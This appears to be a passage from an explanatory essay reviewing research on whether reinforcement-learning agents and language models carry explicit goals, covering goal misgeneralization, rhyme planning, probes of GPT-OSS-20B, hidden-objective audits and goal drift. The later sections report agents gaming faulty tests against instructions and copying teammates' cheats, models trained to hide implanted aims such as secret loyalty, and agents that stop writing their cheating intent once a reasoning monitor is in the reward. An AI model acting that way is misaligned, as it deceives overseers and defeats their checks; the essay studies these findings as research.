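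This comes closer to the replacement test than the route changes in Sokoban did, because Mini and colleagues supplied only a destination and the rest of the network found the route to it.

But the edit may have changed the network's representation of the maze without changing its goal. If the channels encode the cheese's position, and later layers have "go to the cheese" built in, then raising an activation is like showing the network cheese that isn't there. An engineer could redirect the charging robot to the workbench in much the same way.

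Another of Mini and colleagues' experiments supports this interpretation. They calculated how the network's activations differed with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted that difference while the agent was running. The agent then often behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the difference did not make the agent more likely to go for the cheese, as it might have if the difference represented how strongly the agent was pursuing it. The maze network therefore passes the replacement test imperfectly for where the agent should go. Nobody has shown that the network could take on a different kind of goal, such as avoiding cheese.

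### One wrong goal or several tendencies

These results could mean that training gave each agent a single goal that differs from the intended one, such as reaching the right-hand end of the level. They could also mean that each agent has no single goal, but several tendencies that different situations trigger, such as going to cheese that looks close and otherwise heading up and right. Mini and colleagues lean towards the second reading when they describe their network as pursuing "multiple, context-dependent goals".

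Changing course with the situation isn't enough to establish the second reading. Someone who wants to get home but also likes coffee will stop at a café on the way and skip one across town. Likewise, a mouse with a single standard that weighs cheese against the corner could go to nearby cheese and skip distant cheese.

A better test is a level where the usual behaviour would keep the agent from its supposed goal. For example, an obstacle could block the way right in a CoinRun level, so that the only route to the end begins with a long walk to the left. An agent with the goal of reaching the end should take the detour, provided it can see the way and can handle such levels in general, while an agent with only a tendency to move right should get stuck against the obstacle. The permeable wall can't distinguish a goal from a tendency, because an agent trying to get as far right as possible would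 run through it too.

The two readings predict different effects of intervening on the network. If one stored goal guides everything the agent does, replacing it should redirect the agent in every situation, whereas if the agent has several tendencies, changing one should leave the others in place. The maze results fit the second prediction better. The agent was often still drawn towards the top right after the researchers edited the cheese channels, and they could strengthen that pull while weakening the pull of the cheese, without either change cancelling the other.

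Consistent choices might seem to favour a single goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach an object with a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. They trained most of the agents on a second object afterwards. Then they gave each agent pairs of objects, many of them new to it, and recorded which it reached first. They modelled the choices by giving each object a score:

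probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

An object that scores 2 points more than another should be chosen over it about 88 percent of the time. The researchers fitted scores to some of the pairs, and those scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 percent of the others. No such scores could fit the choices of an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

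However, Brown and Young could also predict the choices fairly well by assuming that an object's score is the sum of a value for its colour and a value for its shape. If crosses are worth 2 and red is worth 1, a red cross scores 3. Separate attractions to crosses and to red things would therefore produce a consistent ranking without any stored description of a wanted object. These attractions also persisted, since agents kept favouring features of their first object after training on a second.

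The answer may also depend on when training stops. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained an agent on a grid where the cheese was in the top left corner about a third of the time and in a random place otherwise. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Later it headed for the top left region, passing through the cheese if it could on the way. Finally, it went straight to the cheese.

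Their theory treats learning as a trade-off between performance and simplicity. In an idealized form of training, the favoured policy is the one with the lowest value of

n × G + λ × log n

where n is the amount of experience, G is how far the policy's average score falls short of the best possible, and λ measures its complexity. Suppose going to the corner has a G of 0.1 and a λ of 10, while going to the cheese has a G of 0 and a λ of 50. After 100 games the totals are about 56 and 230, which favours the corner. After 10,000 games they are about 1,092 and 461, which favours the cheese. Real training doesn't calculate these totals, but the agent's shortfall did drop in steps as its estimated complexity rose.

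### What behaviour can and can't reveal

Langosco and colleagues defined goal misgeneralization by behaviour. They compare how probable an agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if it were following a fixed rule with no goal. In a small grid, an agent that went to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. The probability was 0.0674 for an agent that had memorized a route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. This test separates competent mistakes from breakdowns, but it doesn't show that the competent agent stores a goal. The researchers say their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

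Knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and always tries to get the best result for the patient. It has learned exactly how well each treatment works in ordinary patients, and doctors now want to use it for people who take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. The paper gives two world models that agree on everything observed so far. In one, the first treatment succeeds in 20 percent of the new patients and the second in 80 percent. In the other, the figures are 80 and 40 percent. Nobody can tell from the AI's past behaviour which model it has, or which treatment it will choose.

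The same difficulty affects CoinRun, where an agent that sought coins but whose world model placed them only at the far right might also run past a coin in the middle. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that Bellot and colleagues took the agent's goal as given, whereas training can also leave the goal undetermined. It calls an environment ambiguous when two goals lead to the same behaviour there but not elsewhere, and proves that training in such an environment can lead to goal misgeneralization.

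Observers could overcome these problems in principle. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), they can identify an agent's goal from its behaviour if they see everything relevant and can design the test environments, and if the agent always acts optimally and generalizes perfectly. These conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models, according to the paper. The maze agent didn't meet all of them, since it often didn't reach the cheese.

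### Agents with several things to do

Since the same behaviour can fit several goals, other researchers have looked for goals inside agents with more varied tasks. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* examines an agent that plays Craftax, a game similar to Minecraft in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. Probes on the agent's internal activations could predict which item it would collect or make next, but so could probes given only the agent's observations. Using the probes to steer the agent towards other goals failed.

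Changing the weights worked better. The researcher retrained copies of the agent with new rewards, such as points only for killing cows, and transferred the weights that had changed most into the original. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough to make the original perform as well as the retrained copy. The post describes the result as "goal-conditioned reflexes", which fits the second reading. The method is more like recompiling the charging robot's program than giving the robot a new order. But the agent had little need for a replaceable goal, because the rewards were the same in every training game and there was no signal for which task to do.

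A game with a changing target gave a different result. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes an agent that had to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to unlock the way to a gem. A probe on one layer identified the current target with 99.3 percent accuracy. In a test maze with no locks, the agent went for the blue key first 93 percent of the time. Adding the same number to every activation in a later layer made it go for the green key first 94 percent of the time, and it still found its way. Subtracting a number made it go for the red key first, but only 52 percent of the time.

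The agent can therefore switch targets without retraining, although such uniform changes may work differently from its normal switching. The fixed order of the keys seems more deeply built in. With no locks in the maze, the agent could have walked straight to the gem, but it usually fetched the blue key first.

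## Language models: plans and goals found in the activations

Language models have had more varied training than any game-playing agent, because their training text covers most of what people write about. If variety encourages networks to represent their goals separately, language models should be a good place to find separately represented goals. But their basic training rewards only next-token prediction, so they might do well without representing anything further ahead.

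Rhyming verse is a convenient test case for planning because the second line of a couplet has to make sense and end with a certain sound. A model could write the line one word at a time and look for a rhyme when it got to the end, or it could pick the last word first and write towards it.

### Writing towards "rabbit"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) expected to find the first method when they studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

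Single units in a language model usually take part in many unrelated computations, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate a large part of the model using 30 million features, units that are mostly inactive and often respond to one recognizable thing, such as a word or a topic. They could trace which features had activated which others. At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for two possible last words, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features later helped produce the word "like" through features that are active before comparisons.

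Interventions on the original model supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote that the man's hunger "was a powerful habit". They also took features for "green" from another poem and added them to the carrot poem, which had an effect only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "green" or "rabbit" made the model end its line with that word in 70 percent of cases. For example, after a first line ending in "gentle light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

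For a one-word goal, the model passes all three tests. Investigators can read the word from the activations, the line depends on it, and when they substitute another word, the model writes a different line that leads to that word, even if it spoils the rhyme. This is much as STRIPS would have planned for any formula given as its goal. The coding model that Sen Sharma and colleagues studied took its next task from a list in the prompt, but this prompt didn't contain the word "rabbit". The user asked for a couplet, and the model supplied the more specific goal itself, rather as STRIPS turned the precondition of pushthru into a subgoal.

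The goal is very small and lasts for one line of verse. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. They also say their tracing method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are cases where it worked.

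### Other models and other sizes

Anthropic hasn't released the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so other researchers have looked for the same behaviour in models they can download. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 of them, with between 1 and 32 billion weights. They used a simpler intervention, which needs no features. To turn a rhyme with "wing" into a rhyme with "light", they added this to the activations at one token near the end of the first line:

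1.5 × (average activations for lines ending in "-ight" − average activations for lines ending in "-ing")

In Gemma 2 9B, this changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced a correct one. To check whether the earlier words led towards the rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word and had each model complete what was left. Every model chose a word with the intended sound more often than chance would explain. They concluded that this kind of planning is universal and present in models with as few as a billion weights.

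That conclusion may be too strong. The intervention worked in every model at the last word of the first line, but at the line break it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Changing the activations at "wing" may just give the model a different first line to rhyme with, much as raising one activation in the maze network may have made it detect cheese that wasn't there. A model could then write the second line word by word and, near the end, retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line. The completion test shows that the last few words lead up to the rhyme, but writing "bathed in a golden" requires planning only a few words ahead.

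Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two positions in three families of models with up to 70 billion weights. Their probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, and in the largest models of all three families, these predictions were clearly better than those from the next token. Ma and Rui then patched one position at a time with activations from a run with a different first line. The table shows how often the second line took on the other rhyme when they patched every layer at that position.

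| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Information about the rhyme can therefore be read from Llama 3.1 70B's activations at the line break, but the model makes almost no use of it there. In Gemma 3 27B, the influence moves from the last word to the line break about halfway through the network. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads. Their patching experiments used only five pairs of first lines, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between Gemma 3 27B and the other models is too large for the small sample to explain.

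In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) found no plan at the line break in four smaller models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. Adding a feature for a rhyme word there made the model begin the next line with that word in 703 of 720 samples, but did not change the rhyme at the end. Copying all the activations at the line break from a poem with another rhyme changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention. Jacopin presents this as a limit on how widely the Claude result applies, not as a refutation, because the models were far smaller and the features came from much smaller imitating networks.

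Size evidently matters, but other factors must too, because a Gemma model with 27 billion weights uses the line break and a Llama model with 70 billion doesn't. Patching a rhyme also doesn't show that a model has selected a particular word. Gemma 3 27B may carry only the sound "-ight" forward from the line break, which would limit the possible last words without specifying one.

### What counts as planning

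In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue that decoding a future word from a model's activations is not enough to show planning. A model counting 0, 2, 4, 6 needs no plan, but its outputs are predictable many tokens ahead, and a probe could probably read them from its activations. They count a model as planning only if an internal representation causes both the later word and earlier text that prepares for it.

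The simplest test uses the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". It should continue with "an accountant", so a model can get the article right only if the later noun affects it. Among Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion weights, the smallest always wrote "a", and only the largest reliably wrote "an" when it was needed. In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five made "an" more likely, even in middle-sized models that had got the sentence wrong, so those models already had part of the mechanism.

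The same models did much less planning in couplets. When the researchers changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60 percent. But the rewritten lines led up to the new rhyme no better than the original lines did. Typically the model wrote most of the line without using the rhyme, then features signalling that the end was near made it look back for the sound. The largest model sometimes prepared a short phrase, such as "in the night", a few words ahead.

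Hanna and Ameisen may have underestimated the preparation, since they were still steering the model towards the new rhyme when they compared the two lines, and strong steering could hide a modest difference between them. Still, their account of the couplets fits most of the other evidence from open models, which usually represent the required rhyme sound but select the word late.

Their explanation for the effect of size also suggests when training would produce explicit goals. Planning backwards from a word is hard to learn, so a model may learn it only after it has used up easier ways to improve its predictions. Ordinary training also reduces the need for it. If the model would have written "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies the correct "an", and the model continues from there. A model trained with rewards for its own complete answers has to continue from its own mistakes,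 so this training may encourage planning more.

### A map and a route in GPT-OSS-20B

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examines a task closer to Shakey's than rhyming, which concerns only the text itself. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had to reach a goal square in a grid with walls. The prompt showed the whole grid as text, with one token for each square. Before each move, the model wrote its reasoning and then chose up, down, left or right. It chose a best move 97.3 percent of the time on seven-by-seven grids and 78.7 percent on fifteen-by-fifteen grids. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference.

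To find out what the model represented, the researchers took its activations at the last few tokens of the prompt, before it began to reason. They gave a probe these activations and the coordinates of one square, and trained it to identify what was there: the agent, the goal, a wall or an open space. Applying the probe to every square produced a complete map. In eleven-by-eleven grids, a nonlinear probe, which is a small network with a hidden layer, correctly identified 75.7 percent of the squares. A linear probe, which can only compute a weighted sum of the activations, identified 39.1 percent.

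The probe usually labelled the true goal square correctly, but it also labelled several nearby squares as the goal. The square it rated most likely to be the goal was, on average, less than two steps from the real one, even in the largest grids. The maps showed walls less clearly. Accuracy fell from about 75 percent before the model reasoned to 60 percent afterward. The researchers suggest that the model was replacing information about the grid with information about its next move.

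They then compared the model's moves with the best moves on each decoded map, to see whether the maps explained its mistakes. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. If the model was using the decoded map, more than half of its errors came from misjudging where things were rather than from failing to pursue the goal.

This figure warrants caution. A map that misplaces the goal by a square or two will make some wrong moves look right by accident. In the reverse comparison, most of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the real grid, 86.6 percent of them in the smallest grids and 61.1 percent in the largest. Overall, the real grid predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did, so the model must have had better information about the grid than the probe recovered. Allowing several possible positions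 for the agent and the goal improved the match, but it also gave each move more chances to count as correct.

Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once from its activations. The table gives its accuracy on the first move and on the first five, where all five had to be right. Random guessing would get 25 percent and 0.1 percent.

| Activations taken | First move | First five moves |
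|---|---|---|
| Before the reasoning | 41.5% | 7.3% |
| After the reasoning | 66.5% | lower than before the reasoning |

Even 7.3 percent is far above chance, but routes through a grid often continue in a straight line, and a probe could learn that pattern without finding a plan. The results suggest that the model encodes its next move fairly definitely and the rest of the route at most roughly. The Sokoban network's plans were much clearer, and they improved as the network ran longer.

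More seriously, the researchers couldn't show that the model uses the information the probes detect. They made pairs of grids in which moving the agent or the goal changed the best move, and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying activations at any one of the three layers they tested never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer at once always changed it, but this doesn't show that a particular representation of the goal guided the choice. Copying all the activations for the text of the grid is close to giving the model the other grid, and copying all of them just before the answer also copies the other answer.

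GPT-OSS-20B therefore roughly passes the decoding test for the position of its goal. It hasn't passed the causal test, so no one has found a representation of the goal that can be replaced. The information may be spread over many layers, as the researchers think, and if so a better intervention might succeed. Even then, the goal square would be an explicit goal that came from the prompt.

### The belief-action gap

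In October 2026 a group that included several of the same researchers returned to this model with a locked door and a key added to the grid. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, wanted to separate two kinds of mistake. An agent may be wrong about its situation, or it may have the right information and act against it. Their measure is

gap = expected value of the best available move − expected value of the move made

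The expected value of a move is its average value across the possible situations, weighted by the probability that a probe assigns to each. Suppose the probe assigns a 70 percent chance that the agent is on square A and a 30 percent chance that it is on square B. Moving up is worth 3 points from A and 1 from B, so its expected value is 2.4. Moving left is worth 1 point from A and 2 from B, so its expected value is 1.3. An agent that moves left has a gap of 2.4 minus 1.3, or 1.1.

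Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.268 when it reasoned first. In situations it hadn't seen in training, the probe found the agent's exact square 34.8 percent of the time before the reasoning and 13.1 percent after it. So the model's moves became more consistent with the decoded information even though that information became less precise.

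The gap is only as reliable as the values used to calculate it. The researchers estimated these values from the model's own choices, assuming that it tends to move to squares it assigns high values. The estimates predicted new moves correctly 29.2 percent of the time before the reasoning and 45.2 percent after it, while random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. The values estimated before the reasoning are therefore hardly better than noise. The researchers also fitted the two sets of values separately, which makes the two gaps harder to compare.

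Tracking the model's choice during its reasoning gives firmer evidence. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move immediately. Its choice usually stopped changing about halfway through, often hundreds of tokens before it stated a decision. The model rarely changed its choice because it had noticed a mistake. The researchers also asked it about its surroundings at each interruption. Across 682 changes of preferred move, the correctness of any of its answers changed only 14 times. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and walked into it anyway.

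Editing the reasoning text often changed the model's move. When the researchers paired the grid from one decision with the reasoning from another, the model mostly chose the move that matched the substituted reasoning. Adding one sentence in favour of the model's second choice changed the move every time when the model's confidence had been below 70 percent, and 62.5 percent of the time when it had been at least 95 percent.

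Editing activations had much less effect. The researchers picked a stretch of up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning so far, where a probe could measure how decided the model was. Adding a pattern associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6 percent of cases, the same rate as a random pattern. Replacing all the activations in that stretch at the best layer produced the intended move in 20.8 percent. These interventions may have missed the right place, so they don't show that the activations contain no goal. But editing what the model reads is the only small change anyone has found that reliably redirects it.

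### Finding an aim that somebody put there

The goals described so far came from a prompt or lasted for a line of verse. A lasting goal in the weights would be harder to find, partly because nobody knows what to look for. Researchers can test their search methods by training a goal into a model and asking people to find it.

For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to do whatever it believed would earn high scores from reward models, the networks that rate a language model's answers during training. The model also showed behaviours that it had read would score well but that its training had never rewarded, which suggests something more general than a set of separate habits. Four teams then investigated the model without being told its aim, and three found it.

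A test on one model can't show how well such methods work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 variants of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. They trained some variants on example conversations that displayed the behaviour, and others on invented documents that described it. They then trained all of them not to confess. Another language model, acting as investigator, could question each variant and then make ten guesses at its hidden behaviour.

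The investigator identified the behaviour 35.5 percent of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The most useful tool raised the rate to 58.0 percent by making the variant continue many pieces of raw text outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or changed activations helped less overall. The logit lens, which had shown Leela's preferred moves layer by layer, helped little.

How easily the investigator found a behaviour depended heavily on how it had been implanted. With the raw-text tool, the investigator succeeded in 86.6 percent of attempts on variants that had been trained on documents and then given the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. The tool's advantage was modest for variants trained on conversations, and largely disappeared when those variants had also been given the stronger kind. This makes it hard to predict how well the same tools would find a goal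 that nobody implanted.

An audit of a model with an implanted goal shows that a network's weights can hold such a goal and that investigators can sometimes recover it. It doesn't show how often goals form in ordinary training, because somebody chose this one and trained the model until it appeared. Ordinary training has no such step. It rewards good predictions or good answers, which many different internal arrangements could produce.

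The training data may also make an implanted aim unusually explicit. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own secret loyalty is likely to store a description of that loyalty, whereas a model that picked up a tendency from millions of unrelated examples may have only the tendency. Even a successful audit usually identifies only what the model does. Finding that a model flatters users, for example, doesn't show whether its weights contain a description of a pleased user or many habits that happen to please people.

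To show that ordinary training creates a lasting explicit goal, investigators would have to find one that nobody put there, use it to predict how the model behaves in new situations, and show that changing it changes the behaviour accordingly. GPT-OSS-20B is one possible place to start, because it was sometimes drawn to keys it didn't need, but nobody has traced this behaviour to a goal in its weights.

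## Language-model agents: the goal returns as text

By 2026, people were routinely giving language models jobs that take many steps, such as fixing a bug in a large program. The user's request is an explicit goal, which the model can reread before every step. Explicit goals have therefore come back into wide use, written as ordinary sentences instead of the formulas STRIPS used.

### How an agent runs

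*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes a language-model agent as a language model plus a harness, which is ordinary code that builds the prompt, runs tools and keeps track of what has happened. The model only produces text, so to act it writes a request in a fixed format, such as a command to open a file. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the context (the text the model reads before writing more) and calls the model again. The cycle ends when the model writes a final answer instead of another request.

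The context often also contains a plan. The harness may supply it, or the model may write its own, perhaps as a to-do list. The model can revise the plan when something goes wrong.

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied SWE-agent, a harness whose standard prompt contains a four-phase plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch with more tests. In one run, the model DeepSeek-R1 had to fix a bug in the file nanops.py.

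| Steps | What the agent did | Phase of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Found and opened nanops.py | Find |
| 2–3 | Wrote and ran a test that reproduced the bug | Reproduce |
| 4 | Edited the file | Patch |
| 5–7 | Wrote and ran a more thorough test | Validate |
| 8 | Edited the file again to handle unusual cases | Patch |
| 9 | Ran the test again, then submitted the change | Validate |

Shakey went through a similar cycle of planning, acting and checking, but PLANEX derived the checks from the plan and the goal formula. If a check succeeded and the operators were accurate, the remaining steps would reach the goal. DeepSeek-R1 instead wrote its own tests from its reading of the bug report, so the tests could be wrong. Liu and colleagues found that in some other runs the model wrote a faulty test and then repeatedly patched the code without ever passing the test.

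The two systems also differ in how they determine when to stop. STRIPS stopped searching when it could prove its goal formula. In the basic loop of Claude Code, a coding agent, the model judges for itself whether it has finished, according to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*. Asked for a like button, it reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and returns a version it judges to work. The tests may catch a broken button, but they probably won't catch a working button that isn't what the user wanted.

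A language-model agent can attempt any goal that a person can describe, whereas Shakey's users were limited to goals its formulas could express. The agent therefore passes the replacement test over a far wider range of goals than STRIPS did. But a trained network interprets the goal, and no search procedure guarantees that the agent's actions will serve it.

### Plans that agents don't follow

Liu and colleagues call the written plan "only advisory". They examined 21,120 runs, using four models and eight settings, which included the standard plan, altered versions of it and no plan at all. They scored each run with

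compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of the plan's phases that appear in the run, and order is the share that first appear in the right sequence. Fidelity is 1 unless the agent adds phases that the plan doesn't contain. An agent that finds the code, patches it and submits the result without any tests has a coverage of 0.5, an order of 0.5 and a fidelity of 1, so its compliance is about 0.63.

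Without a plan, the model Devstral-small still went through most of the standard phases, while two DeepSeek models usually just found the code and patched it. Training had evidently given each model its own way of working. When a revised plan put patching the bug before reproducing it, Devstral-small often reproduced it first anyway.

All four models still fixed fewer bugs without the written plan, and the drop was especially large for DeepSeek-R1, which had followed the plan least closely. Repeating the plan every five steps helped all four, which is consistent with the plan losing influence as the context fills with file contents and error messages.

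Ignoring a plan can also be sensible. GPT-5 mini tended to skip the reproduction phase on easy bugs and follow the plan more closely on hard ones, so its departures from the plan may have served the goal.

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had models write their own plans. A program then checked whether each agent had carried out its declared steps in order, allowing for extra actions in between. Between 12 and 68 percent of runs passed, depending on the model and the kind of task. Agents usually did much worse on plans with more than ten steps than on short ones.

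The researchers then wrote harnesses that enforced the structure of the plan. The success rate rose from 48 to 92 percent on simulated household tasks and from 36 to 44 percent on software bugs. Following the plan may not explain all the improvement, because the best harness for the household tasks also tried several plans and kept the most promising result. Engineers had in effect put a search procedure back around the network.

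### Drifting away from the goal

An agent that abandons its goal is a more serious problem than one that changes its plan. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this "goal drift" in a simulated investment firm. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, gave the agent one of two goals, to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The two goals required different stocks. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news and emails that favoured the other goal without ordering it to switch.

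The researchers compared each run with one that had no such pressure:

drift = share of budget spent on the right stocks without pressure − the same share under pressure

If the agent spends 80 percent of its budget on the right stocks without pressure and 60 percent with it, the drift is 0.2. The four models tested, all from 2024, drifted by 0.51 to 0.93 when a plainly worded prompt gave them the profit goal, and by 0.25 to 0.37 when it gave them the emissions goal. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" greatly reduced the drift.

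A harder version told the agent to pursue profit for a while as a means of cutting emissions later, then return to the goal of cutting emissions. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought, though in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell all its old stocks. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit.

One possible cause of the drift is that the goal ends up too far back in the context. To test this, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single repeated token, keeping the length the same, and most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with meaningless strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. The models seem to have been copying the pattern of their earlier behavior. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not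 statistically significant.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These showed almost no drift over 30 quarters. But when they took over from GPT-4o mini partway through a run in which it had drifted, several continued in the wrong direction, even though the original goal was still in the system prompt. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to that goal. Most models recovered in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put patients in order, so inherited drift depends a good deal on the task.

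In another of their experiments, an agent pursued profit for 15 quarters, then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to replace profit with emissions as the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, but a version of Claude that reasoned before acting usually succeeded. The record of past actions influenced the models that failed more than the stated goal did. Replacing a goal formula in STRIPS didn't have this problem, because STRIPS didn't use its past actions to determine its goal.

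An agent can also lose the goal text altogether during a long run. When the context grows too long, the harness may replace older parts with a summary, and *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, warns that this can silently erase instructions. But not every breakdown has this cause. The survey reports that in a simulated vending-machine business, every model fell into a "meltdown" in some runs and rarely recovered, and these meltdowns had no clear connection to how full the context was.

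### A key with no door

Drift in the trading experiments came from text that argued for another goal. GPT-OSS-20B, whose activations researchers searched for maps and routes, also went after a key it didn't need, without any such text. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the model first had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal square, and it succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 of 100 runs. Of the moves that weren't on a shortest route to the goal, 75 percent went towards the key.

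In another grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one contained a useless key. The model collected the key in 67.3 percent of runs. It reached the goal 71.4 percent of the time, compared with 75.5 percent in the same grid without a key.

The researchers suggest that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. If so, a trained tendency overrode a written goal. But the prompt still included an explanation of how keys and doors work and an instruction to pick up the key before trying to open a door, so the model may have misapplied that instruction instead. Running the same grids without that explanation would help separate the two causes.

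### When a teammate cheats

The text that competes with a goal can also come from other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested coding agents on problems in which one of the visible tests was faulty, so correct code would fail it. Agents were instructed not to write code just to satisfy particular tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent cheated if it broke these rules to make the faulty test pass.

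Agents running gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7 percent of the time when they worked alone. Other agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' code, labeled with whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. The model's weights and the rule against cheating were the same in both cases.

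Vaid favors the explanation that agents treat the label as permission. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the record suggested the approach "was deemed acceptable". In further support, changing only the record, with a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, lowered the rate of copying from 96 to 68 percent. Even without a cheat to copy, telling single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted led 30 of 68 to cheat.

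However, permission can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat copied it. In the record, the agents also saw code that passed a test honest code could not pass, so they had a method as well as a signal of approval.

The effect partly carried over to a second problem with an empty record. When agents continued in the same conversation, the cheating rate on that problem was 70 percent for those that had seen an accepted cheat and 32 percent for those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. The tendency seems to have depended mostly on the text of the conversation.

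Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A model can therefore follow a written rule despite seeing a bad example, but whether it does depends on its training.

### Does the written reasoning show what drives the choice?

A plan written in plain English easily passes the decoding test because anyone can read it, and it often passes the causal test too. Okcu and colleagues changed GPT-OSS-20B's moves by editing its reasoning. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan that agents had been given, the number of bugs the agents fixed changed.

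But text can influence a choice and still leave out much of what produced it. Vaid cites 2025 work by Chen and colleagues showing that written reasoning can omit the causes of a model's behaviour, and so gives more weight to the experiments with labels than to the agents' own explanations.

Training can widen this gap. In a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, a monitor could detect cheating on coding tasks by reading the model's reasoning. When the researchers added the monitor's verdict to the training reward, heavily trained agents kept cheating but stopped writing down that they intended to. According to a 2026 study by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, penalizing only a model's final actions can also lead it to write reasoning that conceals its cheating, and the concealment extends to tasks it wasn't trained on.

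If an agent cheats but its written reasoning shows no intention to cheat, that reasoning can't fully explain the choice. Part of the cause must be in the network's activations. It could be an explicit goal, such as passing the test by any means, or a learned habit of producing whatever code passes.

Models' reports about their goals are more informative in some settings. Arike and colleagues asked each agent what its goal was at the end of the trading runs. The models that drifted more also stated the wrong goal more often, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated a wrong one. But a correct report does not guarantee that the agent fully acts on the goal. Some of the newer models that Menon and colleagues tested could identify the right goal and put new money into the right stocks, but kept the wrong ones they already had.

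### Do agents still need goals of their own?

One view is that written goals make inner ones unnecessary. An agent that has to do thousands of different jobs needs a goal that can be changed, and the prompt already provides one. Training then only has to produce a network that reads goals well, much as Kaelbling's robot read each destination from a command. A permanent goal in the weights would be redundant at best, and would cause mistakes whenever it conflicted with the prompt. The trading and cheating experiments fit this view, since changing the text was enough to change what the agents pursued.

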